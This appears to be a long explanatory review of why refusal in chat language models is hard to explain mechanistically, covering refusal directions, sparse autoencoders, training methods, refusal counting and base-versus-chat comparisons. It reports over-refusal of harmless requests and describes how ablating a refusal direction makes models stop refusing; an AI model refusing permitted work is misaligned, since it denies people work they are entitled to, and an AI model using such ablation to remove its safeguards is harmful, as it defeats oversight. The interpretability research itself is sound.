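# Why refusal in aligned language models is hard to explain mechanistically

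## What happens when a model refuses, and what would explain it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers turn it into a chat model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, by training it further on example conversations. Part of this training covers requests the model should decline. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked, whatever the reason. Most research deals with refusals of harmful requests, but models also decline requests that are too vague to answer, that need an ability they lack (such as transcribing a recording), or that merely sound dangerous.

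Many developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with enough computing power can run such an open model and record every number it computes while producing a reply. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use these records to try to explain how the model works. Their explanations of refusal are so far partial, and some conflict.

### One request, token by token

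*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) gives an example from Llama-3 8B Instruct, a small open chat model made by Meta. The user asks for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. The model replies that it cannot create content that defames a president or anyone else, and offers to help with something else.

Before the model runs, software splits the request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and wraps them in a chat template, a fixed format that marks whose turn it is. In Llama-3's template, five tokens follow the request: a marker that ends the user's turn, three tokens that open the assistant's turn, and a double line break. These post-instruction tokens are the same whatever the user typed.

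At each token position the model holds a vector of several thousand numbers. It starts out as an embedding, a vector looked up in a table for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), and each block reads the vector and adds something to it. Writing $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$:

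$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one position and one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Information moves between positions only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones, which is why the subscript is $1{:}i$. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own pattern of drawing on earlier tokens. The MLP block works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, so a late hidden state is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks.

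After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Here "I" has the highest probability. The software appends "I" to the text and runs the model again, which produces "cannot", and this repeats until the reply ends. The network generates a refusal one predicted token at a time, like any other reply, and has no separate refusal module or yes-or-no output.

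The first reply token depends on the hidden state at the last post-instruction token, which is why so many studies take their measurements there. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, report evidence that refusals sometimes take shape at these template positions, after the request itself has ended. Arditi and colleagues go further and use the first token as a cheap stand-in for the whole reply. For each family of models they list the tokens $\mathcal{R}$ that usually open a refusal, and add up their probabilities:

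$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t$$

For Llama-3, the list of refusal tokens contains only "I". This works as long as the model begins its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" and its replies to harmless ones with a different word. A helpful reply that began with "I" would be wrongly counted as a refusal.

### How developers train refusal

Training usually starts with supervised examples, which pair prompts with good replies. The model learns to make the tokens in those replies more probable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with openly documented training data, lists 2.27 million supervised examples for the family's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. About 90,000 of them, roughly 4%, come from safety datasets. Another model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the replies in these safety examples.

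Preference training comes next. As *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) sets out, each item consists of a request $x$, a preferred reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$; for safety, the preferred reply can be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

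where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model as it stood before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly to hold the two together. The pairs can come from the model itself. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model answers each harmful prompt three times, and the prompt yields a pair if those answers include both a natural refusal and an unsafe completion.

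Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a separate model grades replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI grade each reply by multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The scoring models receive only the prompt and the final response.

All of these methods score text. The DPO formula, for example, contains the probabilities of replies but no hidden states, so two models that assign the same probabilities get the same loss even if they compute them differently. The safety data in *How I Aligned Your Model* at first paired short task requests ("Write...", "Explain...") almost only with refusals, so a model could have scored well by refusing anything short and imperative, without representing harm. Adding short harmless requests in the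 same form removed this shortcut, but nobody has a list of the others.

Safety training can take a well-documented shortcut, which is to change mainly the first few tokens of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the output probabilities of Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training and found the largest changes there. Even a model without safety training tends to continue a refusal once the reply has begun "I cannot fulfill". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that the later words of a refusal contribute little to learning because the opening words already make them predictable.

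The training method also affects which components inside a model drive refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) trained each of three base models in three ways, using plain examples, examples with written reasoning about safety, and preference pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest measured effect on refusal was an attention head after training on plain examples and an MLP block after training with reasoning. After preference training, the effect was spread over many MLP blocks. The amount of data differed too, because preference training needed paired replies and so used 11,179 prompts, against 20,000 for the other two methods. The finished models also behaved differently. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the three Llama versions refused 59.6%, 42.8% and 34.4% of the time, so the study does not show different mechanisms producing identical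 behaviour. It is still good evidence that knowing roughly what a model was trained on is not enough to determine how it refuses.

### How researchers count refusals

Any claim about what causes refusals depends on counting them, usually by searching replies for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues use twelve phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of them.

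Phrase matching misses refusals that don't use the listed phrases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. In a smaller check on 50 replies in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), phrase matching found only 36% of refusals. It also flags replies that aren't refusals, as in the *sudoLLM* (2025) example of a medical answer that opens by saying sorry to hear about the user's discomfort and then offers advice. Phrase matching counts a reply as a refusal even if it begins with "I cannot" and then supplies the harmful content, so Arditi and colleagues add a second score for whether the reply is harmful.

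The alternative is a judge, another model that reads the reply and labels it. Judges do better on the whole. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 94.0% of replies. The judge in *Beyond a Single Direction* caught 84% of refusals but mislabelled 12% of the answers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested a judge called WildGuard. On replies where three human annotators agreed, WildGuard matched their label 96.3% of the time and phrase matching 90.0%. The annotators disagreed on about 11% of replies. When those replies are included and labelled by majority vote, WildGuard's agreement drops to 89.5%.

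The disputed replies ask for clarification, or state a limitation and then help in part. No detector can classify them correctly until someone defines refusal, and any definition is partly arbitrary. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses written criteria that count a reply as a refusal if it stays on the harmful topic but leaves out the usable specifics. Phrase matching would count the same reply as an answer unless it contained a stock refusal phrase. Newer training makes such replies more common. Yuan and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-5 to give safe, high-level help where earlier models would have refused outright.

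In mechanistic work, an experiment that alters a model's internals may change only its wording, but a phrase counter will still record a change in refusals. In a discussion under their LessWrong post on the paper, Zhao and colleagues left open whether models encode the idea of declining to answer, or whether refusing, for a model, just means producing refusal words.

### Four cases

Sorting requests by whether they are harmful, and replies by whether they refuse, gives four cases.

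| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | *Harmful refused*: it declines to write the defamatory article | *Harmful answered*: it writes the article |
| **Harmless request** | *Harmless refused*: it declines to say how to steal the spotlight from a friend | *Harmless answered*: it lists three health benefits of yoga |

The spotlight question comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which uses prompts like it to test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

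A well-behaved model produces little besides refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. In a sample limited to these two cases, harmfulness and refusal are perfectly correlated. Suppose, for simplicity, that a harmful request shifts the average hidden state by a vector $a$, and that a coming refusal shifts it by a vector $b$. The difference between the averages for the two cases is then $a + b$, and we can't tell from the sample how much of it comes from each vector. Either one could be zero.

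The other two cases let us separate $a$ from $b$. Harmful refused minus harmful answered leaves $b$, because both groups are harmful. Harmful refused minus harmless refused leaves $a$. However, the harmful requests a model answers are not a random selection. They may be milder or oddly worded, and the first subtraction picks up those differences too.

Arditi and colleagues filtered their validation and test prompts so that the harmful ones drew refusals and the harmless ones did not. They acknowledge that the "refusal direction" they found could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful and harmless requests, with refused and accepted examples of each. But harm is only one ground for refusing. Joad and colleagues also include requests that are beyond the model's abilities or too incomplete to answer, and a mechanism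 that explains refusals of harmful requests may not cover those.

### Decodable, controllable, causal

Claims about a hidden state come in three grades. A property is *decodable* if an observer can read it from the state. A behaviour is *controllable* through the state if changing the state changes the behaviour. The state is *causal* if the model normally uses it to produce the behaviour.

In a house with central heating, the boiler's state is decodable from a thermometer in the hall, because a visitor can read it and guess fairly well whether the boiler is running, even though no wire connects the two. The boiler is also controllable with an override switch in the cellar, which can start it at any time, though nobody touches the switch on an ordinary day. The thermostat in the living room is what normally starts the boiler, so only the thermostat explains why the heating came on this morning.

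Four methods recur in the research:

- Probing trains a small classifier, a probe, to predict a property of the input or output from hidden states.
- Steering adds a vector to hidden states while the model runs.
- Ablation removes a component, a feature or a direction from the computation to see what changes.
- Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from another run, for instance a run on a different request.

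A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a model's activations, and successful steering shows that an intervention can control the model's behavior. Ablation and patching can help test a causal explanation, but how much they help depends on the experiment's design, and researchers interpret similar results differently. Arditi and colleagues add and ablate a direction and conclude that it mediates refusal. Joad and colleagues run the same two kinds of intervention but say they are testing "representational relevance" rather than establishing causal mediation.

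### What a full explanation would have to supply

A full mechanistic explanation of why Llama-3 declined to write the defamatory article would identify the particular heads, MLP blocks or features involved, along with their layers and token positions. It would specify what each part computes, for example that one responds to damaging claims about a real person. It would also trace how the connections between parts carry that information from the words of the request to the last template token, how it raises the probability of "I" there, and what keeps the refusal going after the first words.

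An explanation can meet all those demands for one request and still be wrong, so it must also predict how the model responds to requests that weren't used to build it. The most useful tests are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, because an explanation that only tracks harm will predict these incorrectly. If the model refuses the question about stealing the spotlight because of the word "steal", it should answer when asked how to *take* the spotlight, and anyone with the weights can run the model to check.

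## Why does access to every parameter not amount to an explanation?

Llama-3 8B, the model that declined to write the defamatory article, has about 8 billion weights. Someone who read one weight every second would need some 250 years to get through them. There are fewer activations, but they change with every prompt. With 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, a prompt of 30 tokens produces

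$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 30 \approx 3.9 \text{ million}$$

numbers before the reply has begun. The neurons inside the MLP blocks, 14,336 to a block, add nearly 14 million more.

A language model's parameters are hard to interpret partly because there are so many, but also because they have no labels. A phone company's billing records can also run to billions of entries, but a clerk can explain any bill because every column has a name. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its predictions without assigning them meanings, so researchers have to identify the model's parts before they can explain what those parts do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes identifying these parts as a central unsolved problem in the field.

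### More features than dimensions

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to explain a network neuron by neuron, even though neurons look like its natural parts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and attention heads can be polysemantic too. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French, and the network stores it as a direction in activation space.

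Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and has to record three features: the text is in French, mentions a weapon, or asks for a recipe. Only two directions can be at right angles in a plane, so the network spaces its three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_{\text{French}} = (1,\ 0), \quad w_{\text{weapon}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad w_{\text{recipe}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The hidden state is the sum of the directions of the features present. We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction.

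| Features present | Hidden state | French read-out | Weapon read-out | Recipe read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weapon | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| French and weapon | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the read-outs for the absent features are negative, so setting negative numbers to zero gives the exact answer. When two features are present, each is read out at half strength. When all three are present, the state is the same as for a text with none of them. The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together, but it makes individual neurons nearly useless to an observer. The first neuron, for example, has the value −0.5 for both a weapon and a recipe.

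A real model has thousands of dimensions, so its directions can be much closer to perpendicular and interfere less. How much an observer can recover also depends on the method of reading. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review the mathematics in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A linear read-out that must work for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once. Methods that search for a sparse solution can work with a width roughly proportional to that number, so a linear probe may miss a feature that the layer holds. Shi, Li and colleagues also point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because perpendicular features can produce them too when the feature directions don't line up with the neurons.

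### Sparse autoencoders and their defects

The main answer to superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a model's hidden states. It rewrites each hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the encoding and decoding steps as

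$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder produces $z$, which has one number for each dictionary entry, and the function $f$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its entry's direction, a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In the standard version, training minimises

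$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. For Llama-3 8B, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,072 entries, 32 for every dimension, with 80 to 320 of them active per token. Researchers then name an entry, usually by looking at the passages on which it is most active, and treat it as a feature.

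The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ omits part of $x$, and researchers can measure the effect by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A linear formula can predict much of the missing part from the original hidden state, so the missing part is not just noise.

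Average reconstruction scores can also hide what a dictionary leaves out. In some models a few very large activations dominate the score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a dictionary can reproduce this dominant component accurately and still get much of the rest wrong. More generally, training rewards a dictionary for capturing directions along which hidden states vary a lot, and these need not be the ones that matter for behaviour. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that the refusal direction of Olmo 3 7B ranks in the lowest tenth of the model's dimensions by how much activations vary along it. An SAE could therefore leave refusal out and score almost as well.

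The entries an SAE learns also depend on its training data. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) examined a dictionary trained on web text for a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. No small set of its entries could reconstruct the refusal direction, and its most refusal-related entry steered the model less well than the direction itself. Training a new dictionary on chat data fixed this. The result is a problem for the hope that SAEs would find a model's basic units, because those units should not depend on which text the researcher picks.

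The entries can also change as the dictionary grows. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that a single entry for punctuation marks may split into entries for commas, full stops and question marks, and the larger dictionary may have no entry for punctuation in general. In a related defect called absorption, the general entry remains but fails to activate on inputs covered by a more specific one. An entry for "dangerous request" might then fail to respond to requests about explosives, and a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the danger. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries improved reconstruction for all seven designs tested but worsened absorption for six of them.

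The features that a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its random starting values. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared autoencoders for Llama 3 8B that differed only in those values and found that they shared only 30% of their features.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores would reveal a bad dictionary. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions much more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, they froze parts of the SAE at random values or kept them close to those values. On a test of how well another model could predict from a short description where a feature would be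 active, these constrained dictionaries scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. On a test of editing facts, the constrained dictionaries scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

These results show that a plausible label and a good benchmark score are weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing. Shi and colleagues note that the unfrozen parts still learned from data, and that a frozen dictionary did markedly worse in another study, which tested control over a known circuit in GPT-2. For many practical purposes, simpler tools do better than SAEs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, ordinary probes beat SAE features at detecting whether a question could be answered, at least within the domain they were trained on.

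### Effects that don't add up

A perfect dictionary would list the features in a hidden state but would not show how the model combines them. Although every block adds its output to the residual stream, the blocks' effects are not additive, because each block computes a non-linear function of what the earlier ones wrote.

Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, x - 1)$, and two attention heads each add 0.8 to its input $x$. Together they bring $x$ to 1.6 and the output to 0.6. Removing either head lowers $x$ to 0.8 and the output to zero. Tested separately, each head seems responsible for the full 0.6, so the two effects sum to 1.2, twice the actual output.

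Testing combinations would solve this, but there are too many. Llama-3 8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks. Removing these one at a time takes 1,056 runs for a single prompt, removing pairs takes 557,040, and removing triples takes about 196 million. A dictionary of 131,072 features at every layer would give nearly nine trillion pairs. Researchers often estimate effects from gradients instead, which is fast, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that this is a first-order approximation. It treats every effect as linear, but a neuron with a threshold responds nonlinearly.

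Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, tried to include interactions directly. On harmful and harmless prompts, they fitted a formula with a term for every pair of SAE features:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle\, x_i x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and the product $\langle v_i, v_j \rangle$ measures what features $i$ and $j$ contribute together beyond their separate contributions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this step increased the number of features linked to refusal from 110 to 556. But ablating the 556 features changed fewer replies than ablating the 110, so the formula seems to have included features that correlate with refusal but don't cause it. Some refusal features are also redundant and become active only after others are removed, and a formula fitted to the unmodified model cannot capture this.

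### Many routes to the same reply

Training scores only the text of replies, so the network may learn to produce that text in a way nobody would have guessed. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It used Fourier transforms instead of adding the numbers as a person would, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

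Two models could refuse much the same requests while one depends on a single refusal mechanism and the other on several. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to demonstrating this directly. Its defence disables every refusal mechanism found so far while training continues, so the model has to learn to refuse harmful requests in a new way. Repeating the step adds further mechanisms, and a separate part of the training keeps replies to harmless requests close to the originals.

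Training can also leave old mechanisms in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on a model trained with DPO to avoid toxic language. The model still contained the vectors that promote toxic words, but it had learned small adjustments across many components that bypassed them. Someone who found those vectors in the weights might well have predicted that the model would produce toxic language.

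### Refusal comes from two stages of training

The finished weights also mix the results of two training stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text, and post-training turns it into a chat model. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, although many researchers assumed that refusal came entirely from post-training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, on 100 harmful requests. On average the base models refused 48% and their chat versions 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

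Base models can refuse requests even without ChatGPT's refusals in their pretraining data. The web text used for LLaMA 1 predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the model refused about half of the requests, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. The pretraining data for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 could include ChatGPT's refusals, and commenters on the post added that developers now filter pretraining text or mix in synthetic instructions. Kissane and colleagues also tested Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data are public. It refused 13% of harmful requests, and 100% when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant. A base model may refuse partly because assistants in its training text decline such requests, and one commenter guessed that it would predict fewer refusals from a "henchman".

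Kissane and colleagues concluded that in Qwen and Gemma, post-training mostly strengthens a refusal mechanism that already exists in the base model. When they added each chat model's refusal direction to its base model, the base model refused more, and when they ablated it, the base model almost stopped refusing. LLaMA 1 fitted this account less well, because ablation had little effect on its base model.

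Later work has found more differences between models before and after post-training. In Du and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests before post-training and 98% after. The refusal directions of the two versions had very low cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Adding the chat model's own direction made it refuse all of 100 harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. However, the base model's direction produced 85% refusals in a version that had received only supervised training.

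Researchers can follow how refusal develops in Olmo 3 more closely because its developers published copies of the model saved throughout training. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.155 between its base and chat refusal directions. That is about twice what unrelated directions with similar statistics tend to reach, so the base model has a weak forerunner of the chat direction. This forerunner did not grow closer to the chat direction over the last 13 pretraining copies examined. By contrast, the directions that separate moral from neutral text formed during pretraining, and post-training rotated them by only about 40 degrees.

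In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for two models and gives each entry a separate direction in each model. If an entry's base direction has shrunk to zero, the feature should be new in the chat model. They found that the usual training penalty also shrinks directions the base model uses, so many features that seemed new were already in the base model. After they changed the training rule, several refusal features still appeared specific to the chat model, and these responded to different reasons for refusing.

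These findings conflict less than they appear to. Kissane and colleagues mainly moved directions from chat models to base models, and Du and colleagues agree that this works. Moving a direction from a base model to a chat model fails. A plausible reading is that pretraining teaches a model how to produce a refusal and gives it later layers that can respond to a signal to refuse, while post-training builds much of that signal. An explanation taken from the chat model alone would not separate what each stage contributed.

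### Small open models and large closed ones

Most refusal studies use open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. Prakash and colleagues studied models of 2 and 8 billion, and Joad and colleagues studied three of 7 to 9 billion. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models of up to 72 billion. One reason for using smaller models is the compute needed to train dictionaries. A dictionary for one layer usually has more parameters than the layer itself, so most researchers depend on dictionaries that others have released. Joad and colleagues left Qwen-7B-Chat out of their SAE analysis because they found no public dictionary for it. The range of models with public dictionaries is growing. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

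The developers of the strongest commercial models don't publish the weights, so outsiders can count how often these models refuse but cannot read a hidden state or remove a component. The developers can do both, and have trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but others have to take such results largely on trust. Shi and colleagues make this point about a 2026 report on proprietary models by Gurnee and colleagues. Nobody appears to have replicated that report.

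One direction can change refusals in open models of many sizes, which is some reason to expect the same in larger ones. It is not publicly known whether frontier models normally refuse through such a direction, and even the small models differ. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests, refusal in Olmo 3 depended on a narrow signal of harm, while in Llama-3.1-8B it depended on moral content more broadly. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, could reason its way into or out of a refusal. Frontier models now commonly reason before answering too, so an explanation that stops at the last token of the prompt may miss the step that determines whether they refuse.

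### Missing tools, or no short description

Sharkey and colleagues mostly treat opacity as a technical problem that better methods could reduce. They call for methods that decompose the weights as well as the activations, and for models designed to be easier to take apart. The clock-arithmetic network is an encouraging precedent, because it was opaque only until someone recognised its method. Several defects of SAEs have also proved fixable, as with the chat data and the crosscoder's training rule. More generally, a network that handles unfamiliar inputs must reuse the same computations across many of them, which implies that it has a description shorter than a list of its answers.

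A description shorter than such a list could still be far too long for anyone to follow, and the same review contains evidence for this view. Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but in the limit they assign one entry to each data point, which reproduces the data without explaining it. Circuits extracted for a particular task tend to match the model's average behaviour but approximate its behaviour on individual inputs poorly. The dispute is over whether the error can shrink without the description becoming too long to follow.

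How short an explanation of refusal can be probably depends on how accurate it needs to be. A single direction is about as short as a description can be, and it captures part of what pushes a model towards refusing. Predicting which requests will push it that way has taken a much longer description. In Gemma-2-2B, Prakash and colleagues' final list had 2,702 features for 861 harmful prompts, about three per prompt. Better tools may shorten that list, since SAEs split features that belong together, but nothing found so far suggests it will shrink to one feature.

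## What did an early hidden-state study of refusal find?

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to explain refusal from hidden states. They studied open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon, and divided the layers into three stages. They concluded that the early layers recognise whether a request is harmful, the middle layers turn this into a negative or positive "emotion", and the late layers turn the emotion into the first words of a refusal or an answer.

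One of the paper's examples is a request for a defamatory article about a president. In the three-stage account, the hidden state represents this request as unethical within a few layers. Halfway through the network it favours words such as "unsafe" and "sorry", and by the last layer it favours an opening such as "I cannot". Zhou and colleagues attribute the first stage to pretraining. They think safety training mainly supplies the second, by linking a judgement the base model already makes to a negative reaction.

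The evidence comes from classifiers trained on hidden states, words decoded from the middle layers, and an experiment that swaps one hidden state for another.

### Classifiers on the last token's state

Zhou and colleagues took 500 harmful requests from the published benchmarks AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. For comparison, they used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to write 250 harmless requests each. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt for every layer, trained classifiers on 70% of the prompts and tested them on the rest.

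Zhou and colleagues used two kinds of classifier. The first, a linear support vector machine (SVM), looks for a flat boundary between the two groups with the widest possible gap on either side. It labels a state $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, where training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$. The second, a small neural network with one layer of 100 neurons, can draw a curved boundary. They call both classifiers "weak" and reason that if such simple classifiers can separate the states, the language model must already have done the difficult part of telling the two groups apart.

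At the embedding layer, before the model has processed anything, both classifiers did about as well as guessing. After the first layer, accuracy approached 80%, and after a few more layers it exceeded 95%.

The "weak" classifiers had enough capacity to overfit. A hidden state in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers, and Zhou and colleagues trained the classifiers on about 700 prompts. With so many more dimensions than examples, a flat boundary can almost always fit any labelling of the training prompts, including a random one. Zhou and colleagues recognized this risk and cited their result at the embedding layer as proof that the classifiers do not overfit.

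But the embedding layer could not have given any other result. A chat template ends every prompt with the same token, and a token's embedding depends only on which token it is, so all the prompts have the same vector at this position. A classifier that always receives the same input must always give the same answer, and its accuracy is then just the share of test prompts for which that answer is right. This fits the paper's results in a related test with three classes of prompt, where the SVM scored 0.313 at the embedding layer in all ten models.

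Another check in the paper's appendix has a similar flaw. Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled half of the harmless prompts 0 and the other half 1, and found that accuracy on test prompts fell to about 50% in most models. Nothing about a prompt can predict a label assigned at random, so a classifier that had memorised its training data would also have scored about 50%.

Overfitting in this narrow sense is probably not the main problem, because the 95% accuracy was measured on prompts the classifiers had not seen. They learned some pattern that carries over to new prompts from the same sources, but the same appendix gives reason to doubt that this pattern has to do with harm. When the researchers used the classifiers to tell GPT-4's harmless prompts from Claude's, accuracy averaged about 94–97% across layers. The prompts covered similar topics, and Zhou and colleagues say that human readers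 would find them hard to tell apart. Claude's were somewhat longer, averaging 13.9 tokens against 9.8, but the researchers could not establish whether length explained the accuracy.

In the main experiment, every harmful prompt came from a benchmark and every harmless one from GPT-4 or Claude. A classifier would therefore have scored just as well by recognising a prompt's source as by recognising harm.

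*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of experiment on newer models and tested the classifiers on unfamiliar datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier that scored 99.5% on held-out prompts from its own two datasets recognised only 41.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The researchers also tried a simple method that counts words and short phrases in the prompt, without using the language model. It scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, mostly above 95%.

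The early rise in accuracy supports the same conclusion. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier reached 97.9% accuracy on familiar data using the state after the first layer. By then, attention has had only one chance to bring information from the request to the last token. That is enough to collect conspicuous words, but it leaves little room for working out what fulfilling the whole request would lead to. The next section covers how to design a classifier experiment that rules out such shortcuts.

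### Base models score just as well

Zhou and colleagues ran the same classifiers on base models and found about the same accuracy as on chat models, which they took as evidence that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining. Wang and colleagues also found that base and chat models matched, including on unfamiliar data. With the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.6% on familiar prompts and 46.7% on AdvBench.

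The classifier is equally accurate on the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, even though post-training greatly raised the model's refusal rate, as the previous section reported. Whatever the classifier detects therefore cannot be enough to produce reliable refusal. Zhou and colleagues propose that this information could still contribute to refusal once post-training connects the two. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the accuracies would also match if the classifier were picking up topic, vocabulary or writing style, which any good text predictor has to represent.

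Two findings complicate the comparison. First, some base models also refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too* cites an earlier finding that these include the base version of Llama-2 7B, one of the models in the three-stage study. Second, in the same study, Zhou and colleagues also plotted the hidden states with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together. Harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate clusters after eight or nine layers in most chat models, but did not separate well in base models. Safety training therefore seems to change the hidden states considerably, probably by making the difference between harmful and harmless prompts one of the largest in the data. Classifier accuracy does not reflect this change because it is near 100% for both base and chat models.

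When Wang and colleagues asked three chat models whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the requests in each dataset. So the first stage of the account may well be true of the models, even though the classifiers are poor evidence for it.

### Reading words from the middle layers

For the second stage, Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A model normally converts a hidden state into word probabilities only after its last layer. The logit lens does this at an earlier layer, as if the model had to choose its next word there.

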